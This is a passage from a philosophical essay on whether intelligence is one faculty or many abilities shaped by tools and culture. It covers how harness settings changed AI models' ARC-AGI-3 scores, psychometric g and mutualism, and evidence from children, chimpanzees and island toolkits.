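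The harness controls which text enters and leaves the context. In a person, attention and forgetting do much of this, so under the parity principle, part of the harness seems to belong to the mind too. Adams and Aizawa's requirements might instead exclude the whole system, weights included, because it is unclear whether anything in a neural network has meaning apart from human conventions. Philosophers may not settle this soon, but researchers can measure what happens when the harness changes and the weights stay the same.

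### The same model in different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning, the text in which it works out what to do, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

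OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages ("compaction") instead of dropping them. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The size of the gain warrants some caution, because OpenAI was testing its own product and recommends its own interface on the same page.

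An outside test of OpenAI's next flagship model found a similar effect in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, on games it doesn't publish. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the context features its developer designed for it, which for Astra meant preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

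ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works out before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

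How much the harness contributes to the score depends on the model's reasoning effort, so no fixed share can be credited to either the model or the harness. Subtracting one score from the other gives a difference of 37 points, but changing the harness adds about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort makes a difference of up to 45 points in the Standard harness and only about 3 in the other harness, where scores are so close to 100% that differences have little room to show.

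### What a capability score measures

ARC Prize uses the Standard result for like-for-like comparisons because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. The harness provides all the information the model needs, and the model has to decide what to write down. If each model used its own developer's features, differences in scores would partly reflect differences in those features. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It plans to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled.

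Many people compared the wrong figures anyway. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in the news site's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement, so the article's headline overstates the harness's role. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July test, but reached only 38.3%. That test used different games, so the comparison is rough, but a good harness clearly didn't make the two models equal.

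The Standard harness is harder to defend for a comparison with people, because the human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move. By the parity principle, the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves corresponds to something people keep in their heads, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people played. With it, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize cites this figure as effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark.

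The case is different when a model can write and run code, as Astra could when ARC Prize also tested it in a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers couldn't run code and had no scratch pad, so ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of "the model and its tools". This gives Gloor some support, since a capable model made tools that suited its task as it went along. But it could do this only because people had supplied a programming language and a computer.

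It makes sense to draw the line in different places for different purposes. A comparison between models can reasonably leave out features that only some developers provide. A comparison between a model and people can reasonably include retained reasoning but leave out code. A company that wants to know what a system will do in its own office should test the model in the harness it will use there, with all its tools.

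A capability score therefore measures a model in a particular harness, with particular settings and on particular tasks, even when people report it under the model's name alone. A low score doesn't show the most that the weights can do, as OpenAI found when it changed two settings. High scores also depend on more than the weights. Someone who obtained Astra's weights without OpenAI's way of managing context might at first have something closer to the 62.7% system than the 99.9% one, though they might not take long to build a replacement.

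## One general intelligence or many abilities that support one another

Vinding denies that a "special intelligence thing" lies behind people's many abilities. This view is hardest to reconcile with the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at completing patterns of shapes, though the two skills seem to have little in common. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a single number, the general factor or *g*, and have disagreed for about a century over what it represents.

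### How psychologists extract the general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904. *General intelligence*, an explainer for people who worry about AI, cites his finding that students' scores in French and English correlated at 0.67. The square of that correlation, about 45%, is the share of the variation in one score that the other can predict. Researchers have since found positive correlations between mental tests of almost every kind, in many populations, and call this the "positive manifold".

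To extract *g*, a researcher gives many tests to many people and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is their *g* multiplied by the test's "loading", plus something specific to that test. The researcher uses software to look for loadings that reproduce the correlations. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a test's loading is the share of people's differences on that test that *g* accounts for. This share is typically 40 to 50%, according to *g factor (psychometrics)*.

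That leaves a lot of room for other abilities. Linda Gottfredson, a leading proponent of *g*, describes in *g Theory* how John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of studies and found one general factor above eight broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing. She sees each broad ability as basically *g* plus something specific to its domain.

Factor analysis would find a general factor in any set of measurements that all correlate positively. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues imagine a survey of small lakes in which the lakes with clearer water also have more kinds of plants and animals. Factor analysis would produce a *g* for lakes. Biologists already know that the parts of a lake affect one another, which explains the correlations better than some underlying "mental energy" of lakes would.

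*g* also describes differences between people, not what they have in common. If everyone had exactly the same amount of some central faculty, it would create no differences in test scores and factor analysis couldn't detect it. So we can't use *g* to work out what people have that lions lack. It is also a mistake to infer from one general factor that the brain contains one general intelligence module. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) gives this inference as a famous example of confusing differences between people with the way a mind works.

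### One faculty, or shared parts

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that powers everything they do with their minds. Later candidates for the single cause of *g* include the speed of information processing, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. There is ample evidence that these matter for intelligence, but none correlates perfectly with *g*, and psychologists have not agreed that any of them is its single cause.

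Godfrey Thomson, another early critic of Spearman, thought the correlations could arise because different tests use some of the same mental modules. Suppose the mind has 100 independent modules, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25 modules, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The economist Robin Hanson agrees that independent modules would be enough to produce the correlations. He has also suggested other causes, including people's tendency to have children with partners of similar ability, which could bring genes for different abilities together in the same families. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says the research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain rather than a clear difference in its architecture.

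Critics of Thomson's theory raised three objections. First, some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, though they should use few modules. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage can destroy one ability and leave others intact, which is odd if abilities share many parts. Van der Maas and colleagues doubted in 2017 that the findings behind these objections are robust.

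Kovacs and Conway revived the theory in 2016, but in their version tests draw on both specialised processes and executive processes, which are needed in many domains. This makes the overlap between tests less random and supports Gloor's argument better than Thomson's version does. If a few executive processes are involved in nearly every difficult task, improving them could matter a great deal, even if there is no single faculty of intelligence.

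### Abilities that raise one another

The third explanation, mutualism, is closest to what Vinding says about tools. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out uncorrelated and help one another to grow. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies help the child to use memory more efficiently. Their equation comes from the mathematics of animal populations:

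dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, and aᵢ controls how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help from the other abilities, which depends on things like the neurons available for it. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows near the limit, and the second part adds the help from other abilities.

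Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets: xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Writing this for all abilities at once and solving gives

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

where x and K are lists of the levels and limits, M is the table of effects and I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1.

Suppose two abilities each have a limit of K = 1, which is the level each would reach on its own. If each also raises the other with an effect of 0.3, both settle at 1.43. Each gains 0.3 from the other's initial 1, then 0.09 from the other's gain of 0.3, then 0.027, and so on. The table shows four people, one for each combination of limits of 1 and 2, so the two limits are uncorrelated.

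| Person | Limit of first ability | Limit of second ability | Final first ability | Final second ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.53 | 1.76 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1.76 | 2.53 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

B differs from A only in the limit of the first ability, but ends up better at both. Across the four people, the final levels of the two abilities correlate at 0.55, even though no common cause produced the correlation. B and C also have the same total score for different reasons, whereas on the single-faculty view two people with the same *g* have it for the same reason.

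Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When they set every mutual effect to 0.05 and kept the limits uncorrelated, the abilities correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The results looked almost the same as those of a second simulation, in which the abilities had correlated limits and didn't help one another. The positive correlations remained when the researchers removed many of the effects or made some negative. When they made the effects stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the simulation produced group factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

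The help can't be too strong, though. With two abilities, a mutual effect of 1 or more makes both grow forever, which no child's abilities do. (The same threshold matters in arguments about how fast AI could improve.)

The simulations also show that a high *g* loading is weak evidence of whether an ability influences the others or is influenced by them. The sixteenth ability had the highest *g* loading both in a version where it strongly affected all the others and in one where they all strongly affected it. So if reasoning tests have high loadings, this could be because reasoning improves the other abilities or because they improve reasoning.

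### Following people as they develop

Different causes can produce the same correlations, so testing people once can't distinguish between them. For *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. They compared statistical models of what predicted each person's gains. If mutualism is right, a high score in either ability should predict larger gains in the other. A rival theory holds that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, in which case the effect should run mainly from reasoning to vocabulary. The mutualism model fitted best. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more vocabulary.

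*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, with a third round of tests. Simulations also showed that data like these would almost certainly have favoured a rival model if that model had been true. The two studies are good reasons to take mutualism seriously, but neither changed anyone's vocabulary to see whether their reasoning changed. Something else, such as a home full of books and conversation, could perhaps have raised both at different times.

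Schooling comes closer to an experiment, because laws and birthdays partly determine how much people get. In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants. Each extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 point in studies that adjusted for earlier test scores, 2 points in studies of changes in school-leaving laws, and 5 points in studies that compared children just before and just after the cut-off age for a school year. These results show that a cultural institution can raise measured cognitive ability, as Vinding would expect, but not that abilities raise one another, since schools might improve each tested skill separately.

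Mutualism is consistent with the finding that training a single ability often does little for the rest, because the model requires only weak effects between abilities. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising the limit of one ability by 1 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by only 0.19. A psychologist could easily miss gains that small in an experiment, though together they exceed the gain in the trained ability.

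If mutualism is right that abilities become correlated by helping one another, *g* should be weak in small children and get stronger as they grow up. Gilles Gignac's *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this by measuring the strength of *g* in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. *g* grew slightly stronger until about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests taken at different ages. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations.

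Van der Maas and colleagues had already found that the model could produce a strong *g* very early if they raised every mutual effect from 0.05 to 0.065. But with 16 abilities, growth never stops once the effects reach 1/15, or about 0.067. The equilibrium formula implies that at 0.065 a typical ability settles at 40 times its own limit, and that adults' abilities correlate at about 0.99, far more than real test scores do. A version with unequal effects might do better. Infants of 7 and 12 months also show much lower correlations between tests than older children do, which is some evidence of the expected early rise.

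### Genes for everything?

Twin studies attribute 50 to 80% of the variation in people's IQ to genetic differences. The psychologist Arthur Jensen and the geneticist Robert Plomin argued that these genetic differences mainly affect *g*. Jensen pointed out that scores on tests with higher *g* loadings tend to be more heritable, which suggests a common biological cause.

High heritability alone doesn't count against mutualism. In the model, *g* will be highly heritable even if each gene influences the limit of only one ability. A gene that influences one ability also ends up influencing others, because the abilities help one another. If people A to D in the table owed their limits entirely to two unrelated sets of genes, a geneticist would still find a genetic correlation of 0.55 between their final abilities. So finding that the same genes influence many abilities doesn't show that those genes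 all work through a common faculty.

Jensen's pattern is harder to explain. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce it only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, between 0.01 and 0.09. They admit that correlated limits go against the model's aim of doing without a common cause. But correlations that small fall far short of a single faculty, and they think a full explanation may need elements of all three theories, with some abilities much more important than others. Vinding could accept that mixture too.

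### IQ and GDP

Vinding compares IQ to a country's GDP, which summarises many activities but doesn't cause them. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) use mutualism to argue that *g* is likewise an index without a causal role, and that looking for it in genes or the brain is useless if the mutualism model is right. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues contrasted economic indexes with thermometers. Readings from several bad thermometers rise and fall together because the real temperature affects them all, whereas a stock index doesn't make companies successful.

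The comparison shows that a useful number needn't measure a single thing. What it doesn't explain is why people's abilities correlate in the first place. Anyone can add up a country's output, whether or not its industries do well together, but a strong *g* exists only because the abilities do go together. Vinding needs something like mutualism or shared modules to account for this. (Mutualism suits his comparison well, since industries also buy from and sell to one another.)

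The comparison with GDP also doesn't show that the parts are equally important. GDP is only an index, but a country that lost its electricity supply would lose most of its GDP, while one that lost its film studios would lose very little. Some cognitive ability could likewise matter far more than the others.

Vinding adds that nobody seems to fear that a country's GDP will suddenly explode once it reaches a certain level. But in the mutualism equations, the parts can grow without limit if they help one another strongly enough, even without a central faculty. Rejecting the "special intelligence thing" therefore removes one reason to expect an explosion but doesn't rule one out.

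He also considers *global* GDP a far better measure of a randomly selected person's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals than that person's IQ. This is plausible for comparing a person today with one in the Stone Age, but it doesn't help compare two people alive today, because global GDP is the same for both. That second comparison is the one that matters for takeover, in which one agent gets ahead of its contemporaries.

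### Do AI models have a general factor?

AI models' scores on different tests also tend to correlate. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on it, with diminishing returns.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. It estimates a single capability number for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, by finding the values that best predict the scores. This lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks, but it assumes that capability has one dimension. In a separate analysis in 2025, Epoch found that the largest pattern after general capability distinguished models that were good at acting over many steps but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch called this "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude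 models.

The general factor in AI scores has some obvious common causes. Developers with more computing power and better data build models that are better at most things, and developers want good scores on all the well-known benchmarks. These causes lie in the companies and the training, so the factor is no more evidence of a single faculty inside a model than *g* is of one inside a person. To find out whether a model's skills help one another, researchers would have to train it on one skill and measure the others.

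Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that minds can be ranked on one scale. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they argue that there are too many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them. One formula could give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula could give a very different result. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities next to errors that few people would make. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be highly capable, just as people are despite falling for optical illusions.

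Their argument is weakest where it follows Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences and relies on the claim that people's skills correlate poorly. Among humans, scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, and this pattern, called the positive manifold, is one of the best-established findings in psychology. The choice of weights also matters less than they suggest when abilities are correlated. If one model beats another on every task, any formula that rewards success will rank it higher. The weights can change the ranking only when each of the two is better at something, as with a person and a chess program.

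This is why the same number can be useful in one comparison and misleading in another. Language models trained in similar ways have fairly similar strengths, so an index like Epoch's can be a good guide to which is more capable. A language model and a person have very different strengths, so a test that predicts a wide range of abilities in people may not predict them in a model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the example of IQ tests. Solving visual puzzles may go with a broader set of abilities in people, but testing people doesn't show that it does in machines.

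Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same benchmark scores, as Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. "Realists", who think intelligence is one universal capacity, see steady improvement across benchmarks as progress towards general intelligence and regard superintelligence as the main risk. "Pluralists" see it as models getting better at particular benchmarks, and worry about different dangers in different domains.

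But a pluralist can also worry about takeover. An AI system would only need to be better than people at enough of the things that taking over requires, not at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

Chalmers's argument about self-amplifying capacities depends on a correlation between a capacity such as programming and the capacity to take over the world. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's analysis cover reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. A model's score on their general factor may predict how well it does on another exam, but they didn't test whether that score predicts success at winning allies, running a factory or keeping control of a power supply.

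## How human abilities and human tools have shaped each other

If human abilities and tools shape each other, as Vinding claims, human history should contain examples of both effects. Abilities clearly shape tools, since someone had to be clever enough to make the first needle. The claim that tools also shape the abilities of the people who use them needs separate evidence.

### Cooking, numerals and stone tools

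A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Our ancestors could only sustain bigger brains if they ate more or used less energy on something else. Cooking helps with both, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less chewing and digesting. A commenter in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises a loop that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success*. Food processing led to smaller stomachs and bigger brains, bigger brains led to more culture, and more culture made a big brain even more useful.

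There is firm evidence that cooking provides extra energy, but it is harder to show that cooking made brains grow. Brains had started to grow by about two million years ago, while the oldest secure traces of fire in a cave are only about a million years old. So cooking probably didn't start the growth, though it may have sustained it. Cutting and pounding food with stones may have helped earlier. Bigger brains presumably also helped our ancestors keep fires going, by improving their planning and cooperation, but nobody can test this on extinct species.

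The evidence for numbers is better because researchers can test living people. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested speakers of Mundurukú, a language with number words only up to about five. The speakers could compare and add large collections of dots approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. Exact arithmetic therefore seems to depend on a tool that people get from their culture, though the Mundurukú speakers also differed in many other ways from the French adults they were compared with.

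Experiments on memory avoid that problem by following the same person over time. Most people can repeat about seven digits. After 86 training sessions, one person recalled 90, presented at one per second, by turning them into historical dates and placing them along an imagined route. The experimenters chose digits that fitted dates the person knew. The influence of abilities on tools is a matter of historical record, since people who could calculate well went on to make navigation tables and eventually computers.

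Stone tools are a weaker case. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes how working memory and the complexity of stone tools increased in parallel during human evolution. But this doesn't show which caused the other, and the tools are part of the evidence for what extinct species could remember.

Abilities and tools don't always advance together. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a study by Moore and colleagues of 11,667 stone artefacts from a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. *Homo floresiensis*, a species with a brain about a third the size of ours, made the older ones, and modern humans made the later ones. Yet the median number of blows needed to make an artefact stayed the same over the roughly 95,000 years they span.

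### Two steps from none to some

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) uses this kind of feedback to criticise the common analogy that future AI will be to people as people are to chimpanzees. Vinding grants that people beat chimpanzees at many cognitive tasks, but attributes the enormous difference between their situations today to two steps that people took and chimpanzees didn't.

The first step was symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and develop them over generations. The second was cumulative technology, in which people improve on their ancestors' inventions. Vinding calls each a "zero-to-one" difference and argues that neither can be repeated. Physicists can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, for example, so a better physicist could only refine the predictions. People already harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a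 year, and harvesting more would only change the quantity.

Vinding also argues that both steps happened mostly within the history of our species. Early humans presumably had roughly the potential to learn modern mathematics, but had nobody to teach them. Language made cumulative technology possible. Tools like books, telescopes and particle accelerators then improved people's knowledge, which led to better technology. Vinding describes this as recursive self-improvement by networks of people, in which an individual brain accomplishes little on its own.

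The "none" in "none to some" is too strong for technology. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a range of cumulative culture, from simple forms in animals to complex forms unique to humans. Vinding could reply that the human form is so much richer that it is different in kind. But if a large enough difference in quantity can amount to a difference in kind, AI might produce another one.

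Other first steps may remain, such as copying a trained mind, which software can do and people can't. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that this ability, together with potential immortality, could be the next great divide. Vinding's argument is more convincing about comprehension. People have general theories of physics, computation and economics that apply to any future mind, while chimpanzees have no theories of people. But people could understand the principles by which a rival works and still be less powerful than it.

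Vinding also uses chess to argue against the view that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny on a scale of all minds. On the Elo scale, which predicts who will beat whom, a beginner scores about 300 and Magnus Carlsen reached 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would score about 3600, so the best human would be much closer to perfection than to a beginner. He concedes that chess is only one limited game. Much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from years of study with books, coaches and chess programs, so it partly reflects how much culture can improve a person's abilities.

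### Toddlers and apes

If people outperform chimpanzees because their brains are generally better, young children should already do better on all kinds of tasks, before schooling has had much effect. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same tasks, which took three to five hours in total. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward when its container moved, and six were about other minds, such as learning a solution by watching someone demonstrate it.

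| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Understanding which tools would work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire their other cognitive skills from their culture. They call this the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", and it agrees well with Vinding's account. The result for quantities also suggests that humans start with about the same mathematical ability as chimpanzees and learn nearly all the rest through teaching.

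The tie on the physical tasks depends on the stick task, though, which was a single trial. Children did better on all three causality tasks that didn't involve using a tool, and chimpanzees made up the difference on the stick task. Without it, the children average 73% on the physical tasks and the chimpanzees 68%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a general human advantage in understanding hidden causes, including other people's mental states, could also explain their results.

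The tests may also miss important differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. Either apes have little advantage over monkeys, or these tasks are poor at detecting one. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years to grow, so a general human advantage could appear later even without schooling.

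Even the social advantage may not be entirely innate. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that it begins with how infants move. A young chimpanzee can soon explore by itself, whereas a human baby has to stay with its caregivers and learns by attending to them.

Brains are still part of the explanation, because learning from a demonstration is itself a cognitive ability, and the children were far better at it. The study counts against Gloor's position only if he thinks the human advantage is the same for every kind of task.

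### Can a chimpanzee remember more than a student?

Vinding also writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. The claim goes back to an experiment with a young chimpanzee named Ayumu, which Inoue and Matsuzawa describe in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. They first taught six chimpanzees the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In the test, five numerals appeared on a touch screen for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. At the shortest exposure, 210 milliseconds, which is too brief to look around the screen, Ayumu got about 79% of trials right, while nine university students averaged about 40%.

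But Ayumu's mother, Ai, the first chimpanzee to learn to use numerals as labels, did worse than the students. The two chimpanzees also had ten sessions of 50 trials each, plus a lot of earlier practice, while each student had only one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found, in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, that two people matched Ayumu after practising. According to Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, two students trained by Cook and Wilson then overtook him. Matsuzawa has since reported chimpanzees getting eight numerals right about 80% of the time. Ayumu's kind of quick visual memory is therefore still impressive, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees generally have better working memory than humans.

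Researchers disagree about how far chimpanzees' working memory falls short of humans'. Read and colleagues reviewed many experiments and estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, compared with seven for human adults, and perform like children of four or five. *Chimpanzees flexibly update working memory contents and show susceptibility to distraction*, a study of 13 zoo chimpanzees, found more similarity between the two species. The chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched, and some remembered at least their last four choices.

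Vinding's example therefore fails, though his main argument doesn't depend on it. The correction even illustrates his broader point, because people closed a large gap in measured memory just by practicing with a culturally invented set of symbols.

### The collective brain

Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna use the term "collective brain" for the way societies produce ideas that no member could have produced alone. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains that innovation comes mostly from small improvements, lucky accidents and new combinations of existing ideas. How much a society innovates depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they pass skills on, and how varied their ideas are. Any particular inventor therefore matters little, much as a thought doesn't depend on a single neuron.

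If this is right, larger populations should have more complicated tools. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing equipment of ten island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula (about 275,000 compared with 1,100) and about five and a half times as many kinds of tools (71 compared with 13). The pattern has exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, where 8,000 people had 19 kinds of tools, fewer than half as many as the 4,800 people of Yap.

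Collard and colleagues had found no relationship between population size and toolkits in an earlier sample twice as large. Kline and Boyd objected that this sample did not account for contact between groups, which lets people learn from other groups as well as their own. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard and colleagues tested small-scale farmers and herders and found that larger populations did have more tools and more complicated ones, regardless of the risk of losing their food supply. However, *Tool use as adaptation* reports that they found risk to be the better predictor among North American hunter-gatherers. People in risky environments may need specialised tools more than they need many neighbours to copy.

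Even where the correlation holds, it doesn't show that larger populations lead to more invention. Better fishing equipment feeds more people, so tools also increase population. Both effects are probably real, which would fit Vinding's view, but it means we can't use the island data to measure how much larger groups contribute to invention.

Experiments can test, at least on a small scale, whether having more people to learn from improves skills. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) had people learn an image-editing task from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, performance improved only among those who learned from five people. In the last generation, everyone in that group did better than everyone who had learned from one person.

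Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, in which 543 people made paper planes. Flight distance improved over the generations when people could study planes from one earlier participant, but not when they could study planes from two or four, even though this gave them access to better planes. Fay and colleagues suspect that the variety overloaded people's working memory and kept them from picking out the best plane, which would mean that a collective brain still depends on what individual brains can handle.

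Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, also found that groups and individual reasoning both matter. People and programs made virtual artefacts in a computer game. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, especially large groups that were only partly connected, but human reasoning was also important to the innovations. The evidence supports the collective brain as an explanation of why people achieve so much together, but it doesn't show that individual ability is unimportant or that adding people always helps.

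### The threshold before culture pays

Gloor accepts much of this history but thinks it leaves out how the process could start. In his 2017 conversation with Baumann, he argued that there is a sizeable threshold between chimpanzees and humans, above which a species can get all the benefits of culture. Early culture then created an environment in which intelligence was increasingly useful, he said, so natural selection favoured further increases. He mentioned the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals must first learn changes which genes are useful. For example, once everyone's survival depends on copying a way of making spears, children who copy well leave more descendants.

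Baumann replied that the threshold might only reflect who the tools were made for. He thought it physically possible, though not plausible, that a world with tools designed for chimpanzees or elephants could make those animals powerful.

A toy calculation shows how a small difference in ability could act as a threshold. Suppose each generation invents one skill and passes on a share r of the skills it has. The number of skills then settles at 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99. Now suppose that each existing skill also inspires g new ones per generation. The total settles at 1/(1 − r − g), but it grows forever once r + g reaches 1. With r at 0.9, a g of 0.05 gives 20 skills, and a g of 0.11 gives unlimited growth. (Mutualism within one mind has a similar threshold.)

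This supports Gloor, since a slightly better imitator could cross the line and end up with vastly more technology. It also supports Vinding, because r and g don't depend only on brains. Teachers, writing and larger groups also raise r, and a species could cross the line through any of them. Losing people could push a society back below it. Henrich argues that this happened in some isolated populations, which lost the ability to make complicated things such as boats.

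Attempts to educate chimpanzees support Gloor on the starting point. Around 1950 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki at home as if she were a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Apes in later projects learned many more signs or symbols, but none learned a full human language. Vinding can accept this, since he lists the ability to learn language and an orientation towards social learning among the mental differences between the species. European Scientist's *Learning sequential information separates humans from other primates* reports a 2023 experiment by Lind, Enquist and colleagues on a more specific difference. They concluded that other apes lack our memory for sequences, which they consider essential for language and planning. If they are right, the threshold could be in one or two particular abilities rather than in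 general intelligence.

There is also some evidence that culture selects for ability. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals from two closely related species. Sumatran orangutans solved problems better than Borneans, although both lived in similar conditions. In the wild, Sumatrans are more sociable and so have more chances to learn from one another. Gloor's argument predicts this result, but two species are a very small sample. Across birds and primates, *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) finds that the relevant brain regions are larger in species with more innovation, tool use and social learning. According to *Animal and human innovation*, Muthukrishna and Henrich believe that such feedback partly explains why human brains are exceptionally large.

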